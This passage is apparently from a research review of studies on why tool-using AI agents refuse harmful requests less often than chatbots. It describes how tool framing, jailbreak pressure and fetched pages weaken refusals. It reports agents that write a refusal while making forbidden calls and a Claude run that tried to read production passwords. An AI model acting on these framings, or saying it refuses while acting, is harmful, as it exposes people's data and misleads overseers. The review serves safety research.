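The drops in refusal rate range from 10.9 percentage points for Claude to 40.2 for GPT-OSS. Every request is paired, so GPT-OSS must have switched from refusing to complying on at least 40% of the pairs.

Models complied with more than half of the tool-framed requests for harms such as fraud and discrimination, but still mostly refused to produce hate speech. This makes sense because hateful text is recognisable whichever tool publishes it, while each step of a fraud can look ordinary on its own.

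In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) inspected the tool calls themselves. They wrote each request in three versions: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and a second tool version that adds pressure or jailbreak-style framing. They gave five open-weight models 384 of these three-version sets each, all containing harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program then checked every call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

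Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is

(requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

The last column of this table gives it for the version without added pressure. The first column is calculated from their refusal rates.

| | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
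| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289. Added pressure raised the divergence between chat and tool use to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but it didn't change the divergence for Llama or Command R and slightly lowered it for Gemma.

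Conditioned divergence rises when a model refuses a request in chat but acts on it with tools, and it does not fall when the reverse happens. Suppose a model refused requests at random, with a probability of 75%, whether or not it had tools. With tools, it would fail to refuse a quarter of the requests it had refused in chat, so conditioned divergence could reach 25% even though the tools had changed nothing. Real refusals are less random than this, because some requests are much easier to recognise as harmful than others. Still, Qwen's figure is the only one of the five that is too high for this kind of chance to explain.

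The first two columns are less alarming than the third. Qwen did much worse with tools and Llama slightly worse, but the other three made unsafe calls on a smaller share of requests than they failed to refuse in chat. The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because a model that makes no unsafe call may still write something harmful. A model can also make few unsafe calls because it rarely uses its tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of the legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so we can't infer much about its judgement from its low score.

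Both models were still less likely to make unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused and about 48% of those it had not. The implied rates for Qwen are 52% and about 62%, so its refusals in chat poorly predicted what it would do with tools.

### Whether both requests look equally harmful

A model can refuse a request only if it recognises the harm, and a list of refunds looks more innocent than a request for help with theft. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* used a second language model to check that the paired prompts had the same meaning, and that model judged all of the original pairs and 98.9% of the expanded set equivalent. But a judge that compares two prompts can use the direct one to interpret the other, whereas the model under test sees only one at a time. The check therefore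 shows that the paired prompts have the same intent, but not that the intent is equally easy to recognise in both.

The study by Gupta and colleagues has a similar problem. Its chat prompts never mention tools, while its tool prompts ask for specific tools by name, so the wording changes along with the setting. A fuller design would also give the chatbot the procedural wording of the tool prompts and the agent the direct wording of the chat prompts.

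*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) comes closer to this. It tested models that accept images as well as text, with and without tools, using either a short prompt or one that laid out a structured reasoning loop. Tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 3.8 points with the short prompt and 4.2 with the structured one. The similar increases suggest that the tools themselves had an effect, though a far smaller one than in the tool-framing study. However, at least one of the tools only zoomed in on an image, and a model may behave differently when it can move money.

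*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that records whether an agent refuses and how much of the harmful task it completes, and introduced tools in stages. Refusal was highest in ordinary conversation, fell when the models had tools available, and fell further in a condition called "tool action". In one version of the tools-available stage, the system prompt listed the tools without telling the model to use them. Having tools available therefore seems to reduce refusal somewhat, but the largest reported drops probably also reflect requests that are harder to recognise as harmful.

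### Refusing in words while acting

A model can also contradict itself within a single run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for agents that wrote a refusal but carried out the request anyway. They tested six models in six regulated fields, including finance, law and computer systems management. The agents had simulated tools whose data included invented personal details. Some scenarios asked the model to play a character who ignores rules, some claimed false authority or an emergency, and others simply asked for restricted data. Of the 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 involved harmful requests and the rest involved legitimate ones for comparison.

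For a run *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. The benchmark then defines four outcomes:

- TC-safe: *F*(*x*) is empty, so the model attempted no forbidden call.
- T-safe: the final message contains a refusal and none of the planted personal details.
- GAP: the run is T-safe but not TC-safe.
- LEAK: the run is not TC-safe, and the final message contains planted personal details.

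The benchmark compares what a model says with what it does in response to one request, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as a comparison between chat and tools. Using one request avoids the problem of unequal wording. But every run included tools, so the benchmark cannot show how the same model would have behaved as a chatbot.

Cartagena and Teixeira emphasise that 219 GAP cases occurred even when the system prompt contained explicit safety instructions. Each of the six models had roughly 750 harmful runs under that prompt, or about 4,500 in total, so the GAP rate was about 5% overall and between 1% and 7% for individual models. Legal scenarios accounted for 108 of the 219 cases.

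A model that never refuses in words has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate does not mean that a model is safe. A more informative measure is the share of runs with a refusal in the final message that also contained a forbidden call. Under the safety instructions, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, it was 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 runs) and 7.2% for Claude.

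Open compliance was more common than contradiction. Under the neutral prompt, Claude retrieved restricted data and repeated personal details in 11% of harmful runs, and the other five models did so in between 42% and 57%.

### The effect of the system prompt

All the system prompts in this experiment told the model to use its tools to help the user. The neutral version added nothing. The safety version also told the model to check that an action was authorised and to explain any refusal. The tool-encouraging version told it to call tools first and to use every available tool. The table gives the share of harmful runs in which the model made no forbidden call.

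| | Neutral | Safety instructions | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points, more than any drop in the tool-framing study. Agents usually need longer instructions than chatbots, and those instructions tend to encourage tool use. A comparison that gives the agent a different system prompt may therefore measure the effect of the prompt as well as the tools.

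The wording of the user's request had less effect. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote one version of each request that named the tools and another that stated only the goal. GPT-5.2 was about 10 points less safe when the request named the tools, but the other five models showed no significant difference. So naming the tools probably doesn't explain all the divergence that Gupta and colleagues found, though they tested different models.

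DeepSeek is the exception in the table. It used tools less when the prompt encouraged it to use them, averaging 1.8 calls per run instead of 3.4, and made fewer forbidden calls as a result. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

They also attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools, since it made no tool call in 74% of harmful runs under the neutral prompt. When the models did call a tool, Claude was safe in 24% of runs and the others in 11% to 15%. But a model that recognises a harmful request and makes no call has refused it, so leaving out those runs removes Claude's successes from the comparison. We would need to know how often Claude calls tools on legitimate requests to distinguish refusal from a general reluctance to use them.

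Gupta and colleagues varied the system prompt in a similar way. Safety instructions cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. It fell only from 63% to 39% for Qwen and barely changed for Mistral.

### When an attempt counts as harm

The GAP benchmark counts a run as unsafe as soon as the model attempts a forbidden call. Its simulated tools return all their data to anyone, and its text score covers only the message written after the last call. An agent that opens a file, sees that it is confidential and declines to share the contents therefore counts as a GAP case, as does one that deliberately sends private data elsewhere and then refuses in words.

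Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that in a real system the query itself would already be a violation. They also say exploration is hard to credit as the explanation because 167 of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call. But an agent that was exploring, realised what it had found and stopped would also make only one such call.

One of Claude's runs shows how much an agent's safety can depend on the software around it. A user asked Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its reasoning, Claude identified the jailbreak and resolved not to bypass any security measures. It then tried to read four production passwords and access keys, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. Software blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

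The experiment also compared runs with and without such blocking. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced leaks by between 6 points for Claude and 31 for GLM. It did not detectably change the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden action, but the samples were too small to reveal a change of less than about 10 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches forbidden actions but does not deter models from attempting them.

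Cartagena and Teixeira's design could hardly have produced any other result for attempts, because a model doesn't learn that enforcement is active until the software blocks a call, and by then the run already counts as unsafe. A test of deterrence would have to warn the model in advance or count further attempts after the first block. They leave behaviour after a block for future work, but mention early signs that some models stop while others try a different tool.

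What to count matters even more in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026). The study simulated a bank that forbids customers to transfer more than $1,000 or to split a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same prompts and rules with and without a transfer tool. With the tool, Llama broke the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the prompt presented the transfer. The paper contrasts this with a rate of 0% in text.

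A chatbot with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the 0% is true by definition. The nearest equivalent in chat is advice that breaks the rules, which the researchers recorded separately:

| | Llama, text | Llama, tools | Mistral, text | Mistral, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
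| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Even in this fairer comparison, Llama did far worse with tools in most settings. Mistral's results were more mixed, and tools made no difference for plain requests or emergencies. Mistral's results also contradict the paper's abstract, which says that both models complied perfectly in text.

Yu and colleagues ran the tool condition in two versions, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that let them through. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed them in 41% in the permissive version. The researchers interpret the gap as harm that enforcement prevented, but the permissive version had no enforcement, so something else must have caused the difference. In their worked example, the model splits a $2,000 payment in the permissive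 version but tries to send it all at once in the blocking version. Its first call should have been the same in both, because the prompts were identical and the researchers had turned off random sampling.

The experiment is also narrower than the others. Its requests are ordinary payments that exceed a limit, so it tests whether a model follows a rule, not whether it refuses to help with a crime. The results for Llama 3.1 (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023) don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would behave.

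### How reliable the scoring is

Programs that look for forbidden calls give the same verdict every time, but they can misclassify legitimate work. In the GAP benchmark, they flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs. Claude had no false alarms, but DeepSeek had them in 14.2% of its runs, enough to make it look less safe than it was. In one case, a user asked DeepSeek to check a single setting, and it also requested the whole configuration file. Gupta and colleagues reported false-alarm rates between 1.4% and 3.4%, depending on the model.

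Deciding whether a message is a refusal takes more judgement. Cartagena and Teixeira searched for set phrases such as "I cannot", and a language model's labels matched the results 97.1% of the time. Nearly all the mismatches were refusals that the search missed, so the reported GAP rates are probably slightly too low. Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and found that Claude Fable 5's labels matched its labels on 97.4% of a sample. Both models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, so agreement with human readers would be stronger evidence.

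### What developers report about current models

The safety results that companies publish with each major model cover more recent systems than most of the research does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes tests of single harmful messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the new model's replies did not help with the harm, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, the new model's share was 99.53%.

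Most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model typically refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details meant to reduce harm. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and marked many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, when acting as an agent, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The company had also reported little change with Mythos 5, which it said scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. In a separate automated audit, however, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

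These results show that a model's performance in chat can get worse while its refusals as an agent stay steady. But the two tests use different requests, so comparing their scores can't establish whether Mythos 5.1 is safer as a chatbot or as an agent. If a model refuses 95% of one set and 90% of another, the requests in the second set may just be harder to judge. The main weakness in chat, giving too much detail about drug use, also has no obvious counterpart in a request to write malicious code.

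OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every chat safety test. Astra was also better at recognising harm and avoiding harmful actions in agentic conversations, including some where it could act through connected services. The agentic tests score the model's actions as well as its final reply, so they would catch an agent that refuses in words but takes the harmful action anyway.

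OpenAI built its chat tests from difficult real conversations in which its existing models had responded poorly. The company notes that the failure rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. A newer model may also do better on these cases because they were chosen for older models' failures, even if it is no safer overall. The agentic tests also draw on challenging conversations from real use, but they aren't matched to the chat tests, so comparing the two doesn't show how giving Astra tools changes its refusals.

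Outside testers have found less refusal in some kinds of agentic work. In July 2026, the trade publication TechInformed reported on a study of eight leading models running as cybersecurity agents. Six almost never refused, and only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to a meaningful extent. The scenarios ranged from legitimate security work to clear attacks, so many did not call for refusal. The study also tested OpenAI models from an earlier generation than Astra.

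Models also increasingly recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which a judge looked for signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the newer model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The figures come from the behavioural audit, not the refusal tests, but awareness could also distort a paired comparison of chat and agent refusals. If a model recognises an imitation payment system as a test more easily than it does a chat message, it may refuse more often as an agent in the laboratory than it would with real money.

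## Why does refusal training carry over only in part?

Chat training has some effect on agents, since most of them still refuse many harmful requests. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the effect is weaker than in chat. Some concern how developers train the model, and others what is in its prompt when the harmful request arrives.

### How agent work differs from safety training

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young offer the broadest explanation. They examine the assumption that a model's answers about a described situation predict what it would do in a real one with a scaffold around it, which they call scaffold-generalisation. They mainly criticise questionnaire-style safety tests, in which the model reads a scenario and says how it would act. They extend the argument to safety training because the leading methods also reward good text replies to short inputs. In both cases, good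 behaviour has to persist through four changes.

An agent's *inputs* are longer and messier than a questionnaire's. In their example, a company is about to replace a model with a version that has had more safety training. In a questionnaire, the model is told this and asked whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. An agent at the same company would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about the update, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice.

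An agent's *outputs* are more varied. Questionnaires usually offer a few fixed answers, while an agent combines small actions into long sequences, and each action may look harmless. Its *interactions* last longer. The result of each action affects the next, so a problem may appear only after the agent has acted. Its *internal processing* also differs, because the scaffold prompts the model to plan, reason in steps and consult stored notes.

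Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence for each difference. Models often change their answers when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. Jailbreaks work better over several turns, and models make more mistakes once their earlier replies contain mistakes. On internal processing, they cite a method that makes models safer by training them to reason about written safety rules before answering.

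The last example shows that a difference from ordinary chat can also improve safety. The argument is a good reason to expect agents to behave differently from chatbots, but not necessarily worse. Sensitivity to wording, for instance, should raise refusals in some cases and lower them in others, so there must be a more specific reason why refusals usually fall.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and concede that it is still an open empirical question whether scaffold-generalisation holds. They expect training inside a scaffold to help, but a developer can't train a model in every scaffold that customers will build, so good behaviour would still have to carry over from one scaffold to another.

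*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether training on written refusals changes what a model does with a tool. The researchers trained seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of the examples contained tool calls. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 different harmful requests.

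Mistral Nemo's harmful use of the tool fell by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes 3's by 54.8 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 19.6. All three still used the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests, so they had not just stopped calling it. Results for the other four models were inconclusive. Two models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one called it less often, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once and treat the results as a pilot.

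One popular explanation, that an agent has separate pathways for language and action, can account for only some of these results. Yu and colleagues describe two such pathways and argue that text training does not directly govern the choice of tools. This fits the runs in which a model refuses in words but still acts. In the experiments by Nawal and colleagues, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. But training on written refusals alone reduced harmful calls in three models, so the two pathways can't be fully separate.

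### Recognising harm without refusing

A model with tools might refuse less often because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and acts anyway. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the model's internals.

Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests, μ(harmful), and for many harmless ones, μ(harmless), and compute

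*r* = (μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)) / ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖

The result is a unit vector *r* that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. Projecting a new request's activations onto *r* measures how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Comparing requests that the model refused with those it carried out gives a refusal direction in the same way.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* applied this method to eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. When the models had tools, a harm direction computed from chat prompts still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore kept much of their information about which requests were harmful.

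In chat, most models refused even requests that registered as only slightly harmful. With tools, they tended to comply until the harm signal crossed a much higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the weakest signal, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

Much of the drop in refusals came from adding descriptions of the tools, even when the model was told to reply in ordinary English. Adding them produced 35% to 88% of the total drop when the system prompt encouraged tool use, and 23% to 62% when it no longer told the model to call tools. A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference by itself. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), which uses internal refusal signals to look for the source of the problem, also points to the tool descriptions.

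Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weaker internal signal causes unsafe tool calls. They measured the signal as a projection onto a harmful-minus-harmless direction. In four of their five models, this projection was lower with tools than in chat, and in all five, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call. They then reset the projection to its chat value while the model was using tools and counted how many unsafe calls this prevented.

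| | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% |

The weaker signal does not seem to be the whole cause, because restoring it removed nearly all the unsafe calls only in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Even Gemma mostly stopped calling tools instead of calling them safely. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

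The direction may also measure something other than refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed it from the models during chat, Command R, Mistral and Llama refused less, as expected, but Qwen and Gemma refused more.

One study found that information about harm survives, and the other found that the signal weakens. Both can be right, because harmful requests still rank above harmless ones if tools lower every request's projection by a similar amount. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that tools shift a model's activations in many directions, and no more along the harm direction than along random ones. The drop that Gupta and colleagues measured could be part of this general shift.

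Neither study shows where the change comes from. It could arise when the model first learns to predict text, when it learns to refuse, or when it learns to use tools. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so models that reason at length before acting may behave differently.

### Fetching a page and reading it

Agents often read material that a chatbot would not have. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studies how this material affects a model's answers. Its experiments, called AgentREVEAL, give a model a harmful request with or without a web page on the same subject. They used 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real pages. No attacker had altered the pages, and many of them argued against the harmful act. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help). The table gives averages over eight open models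 with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

| Condition | What the model gets | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The text of the page, then the harmful request | 2.47 |
| Agent | The harmful request, which tells it to fetch the page | 2.66 |
| Deferred | A harmless request to fetch the page, then the harmful request | 2.44 |

More than three quarters of the rise in the score comes from the page rather than the tool. Pasting the page into the prompt raised the score by 0.67 points, and having the model fetch it with a tool added another 0.19. However, three of the eight models scored slightly lower when they fetched the page than when it was in the prompt.

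Timing had about as large an effect as the tool. Scores were 0.22 points lower in the deferred version, where the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. The deferred version also has two turns, which gives the model an extra chance to refuse, but this seems to explain only part of the drop. Adding an unrelated harmless exchange to the ordinary version lowered scores by only about a third as much.

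These are averages on a scale that starts at 1, so a rise of 0.86 is hard to interpret. The share of answers that scored 3 or higher is clearer, and it rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

Using a tool did not by itself weaken refusals. When the tool returned a page on an unrelated subject, the average harm score was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. Relevant pages increased harm, and even those with warnings and counterarguments to the request raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuations.

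The fire warden's page contained no threat that the model could have copied. The harmful details in these answers were often missing from the page, which suggests that the page prompted the model to use knowledge it already had. Hiding words specific to the harmful subject restored refusals, even though the page still argued against the act.

The effects were much smaller in some commercial models. Warning pages raised scores by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. Commitment bias appeared in five of the six commercial models and reversed in DeepSeek-V3, which gave more harmful answers when it fetched the page first. All of these models are old as of late 2026.

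AgentREVEAL also scores only what the model writes. It can help explain why an agent gives harmful advice after reading a page, but it does not show that reading a page makes an agent more likely to send money to the wrong person.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* proposes a related explanation, which it calls context dilution. As tool results accumulate after a harmful request, the request becomes less prominent in the model's input, and the model focuses on reporting what its tools found. Repeating the request and its image just before the final answer restored some refusals.

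### Training on harmless agent tasks

Developers often turn a chat model into a better agent by training it on examples of completed tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this weakens refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained three open models on web browsing and on coding, and two commercial models on coding alone. The table shows how the coding agents responded to harmful tasks before and after training.

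| | Completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

After training, every model completed more harmful tasks and refused fewer. But training also made the models more capable, which raises the completion rate even if they are no less likely to refuse. Qwen's completion rate on harmful coding tasks rose by 28 points, while its refusal rate fell by only 3. On harmful web tasks, its completion rate rose from 14% to 57% even though it refused more often. Llama gives clearer evidence that training weakened refusals, because it refused 20 of 63 harmful web tasks before training and 5 after.

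Llama could still refuse after the training. Before training, all its refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", but afterwards it was far more likely to begin with words that started the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced each reply to begin with "I can't", the model refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks also fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. The trained model still internally represented phrases such as "hacking tools" as harmful, but this signal was weak at the point where the reply began.

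Studies of more general training have found the same pattern. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after further training and found that harm remained readable in their activations while refusals declined. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that produces refusals. It notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can sometimes cause this. Training on agent tasks may therefore weaken refusals no more than other harmless training does.

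Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts instead of giving it examples to copy, can have a similar effect. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) studied Qwen and Llama models that had learned to search through reinforcement learning. They usually handled a harmful request by searching for something harmless. But as with commitment bias, they were less safe once they had begun to act. When the researchers made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their queries was up to 68.6% lower than that of the original models.

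*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) looked at a different kind of harm, leaking confidential information. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 examples of tool use, then ran it 1,000 times in a scenario where it could leak. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. This rose to 15.5% after training on harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% with examples of the same tasks written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.3% with a public set of tool-use examples.

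Dixit also tried examples in which an agent interfered with other programs or used resources without permission. Training on these examples raised leaking to 24.9%, and removing the harmful steps first lowered that only to 24.6%. The remaining steps may therefore also carry some trace of how the examples were produced.

This is evidence that harmless agent training can change a model's behaviour, but not that it weakens refusal, since nobody asked the model to leak anything. The experiment used one model and one version of the scenario. It did not compare the results with training on harmless data unrelated to tools, so tool use may not have caused the increase. Other kinds of misconduct did not rise in the same way. After harmless training, blackmail stayed at or below its original rate of 0.6%, and tests for scheming found none.

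A model has the same weights with and without tools, so further training can't directly explain why it refuses less as soon as someone gives it tools. Training could still be an indirect cause, because developers train most chat models to use tools before releasing them, and this may teach the models to be more permissive when tools are present. No experiment covered here has compared the same model before and after that training. Agents that train on their own successful runs could lose safe behaviour in a similar way.

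### The start of a session

Safety tests usually give an agent a harmful request as its first task, although a working agent may have done many ordinary tasks before it receives one. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, built a benchmark called SODA to test whether those earlier tasks affect safety. It has 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account, an email inbox and a health service. Before each harmful request, the agent completes between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judges whether the agent did or tried to do anything harmful.

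The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of seven open models handled safely.

| | No earlier tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 46% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59% | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53% | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62% | 68% | 72% | 75% |
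| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 88% | 90% | 92% |

All seven models were 9 to 52 percentage points safer after 20 ordinary tasks that contained nothing about safety. The two Llama models got most of their gain from the first task, while Qwen3 4B improved more gradually. Safety also rose when the researchers added ordinary tasks before two existing benchmarks, by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent Safety Bench, which has less obviously harmful requests.

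Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the earlier conversation to see which part mattered. The results for Llama 3.3 70B show the method. Its safety rate started at about 24% and reached these levels after 20 exchanges:

| Earlier requests | Earlier replies | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 62% |
| Real | "Sure, I can help" or similar | 86% |
| Real | Empty | 75% |
| Random text | Real | 26% |
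| Empty | Real | 49% |
| Empty | Empty | 57% |

The requests made more difference than the model's own replies. Averaged over all seven models, adding real requests to an otherwise empty conversation raised safety by 17 points, while adding real replies raised it by 8. But Qwen3.5 9B was safer when both sides of the conversation were random text (77%) than after real tasks (67%).

The 86% in the table is also less impressive than it looks, because when the earlier replies were only friendly agreement, some models learned from them to answer in words and stopped using their tools. This avoids harm but leaves useful tasks undone. On one test of ordinary tool use, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 78% to 50%. After real tasks, scores on ordinary tool use changed by −4 to +8 points, so inactivity can't explain the main result.

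Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks gradually activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more careful. They found that as the number of tasks increased, the models' activations moved from a region associated with unsafe behaviour to one associated with safe behaviour. This shows that the model's internal state changes before it responds, but not that the change is a persona. Ordinary tasks might also make a harmful request stand out by contrast.

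SODA found that agents are least safe on their first request, which contradicts the view that safety always erodes as an agent works for longer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expected bad behaviour to be more common over long contexts, because safety training concentrates on short ones. By that reasoning, an agent should be safest on its first request, which most resembles a single chat message.

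An agent's safety depends on the content of the conversation as well as its length. In SODA, agents complete harmless tasks before receiving a separate harmful request, and this can make them safer. Agents can become less safe in context dilution, where the harmful request comes first and tool results pile up after it, and in many jailbreaks, where an attacker moves towards the harmful request over several turns.

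Refusals may change again in very long contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added large amounts of text to agents' prompts and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, rising in some models. It suggests that something other than safety training may have caused some of the extra refusals. Grok 4 Fast accepts up to 2 million tokens but performed much worse at 100,000 than at shorter lengths. SODA's 20 tasks are short, so they do not test contexts of that length or agents that spend days on a single job.

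### Which explanations fit together

The internal evidence suggests that open models with tools often detect the harm in a request and act anyway, at least when the request is fairly explicit. This conflicts with the explanation that models fail to recognise harm when they have tools, a problem that better recognition would solve. Requests that hide their purpose, such as a plain list of fraudulent refunds, are a separate problem.

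*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong kind of safeguard because an action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, and the text the model sees doesn't show what that authority is. This explanation fits the refund agent that goes on to search a year of orders without permission, but it fits AgentHarm less well, because AgentHarm's requests are harmful whoever makes them. The paper also concludes that training can't make actions safe. That conclusion is too strong if it covers requests like AgentHarm's, since refusal training reduced harmful tool calls in three of Nawal and colleagues' models.

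Most of the other explanations can be true at the same time. Training may make a model more permissive when tools are present, a relevant page may weaken its refusals further, and earlier ordinary tasks may strengthen refusals. These effects might overlap, though, and none of the experiments varied all three at once.

The cold-start effect doesn't explain why agents are less safe than chatbots, because a chatbot also begins without any history and usually refuses harmful requests. SODA had no chat condition, so it can't show whether 20 ordinary tasks make agents as safe as chatbots or only bring them closer. It does suggest that tests which begin with a harmful request measure agents when they are least safe.

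The explanations also differ in how widely researchers have tested them:

| | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for refusal with tools | Eight, 8 to 70 billion parameters | None |
| Relevant pages weaken refusals | Eight, 3 to 32 billion | Six, often with small effects |
| Harmless agent training weakens refusals | Three, 7 to 9 billion | Two |
| Agents are least safe at the start | Seven, 4 to 70 billion | None |
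| Written refusal training reduces harmful calls | Three of seven, 3 to 12 billion | None |

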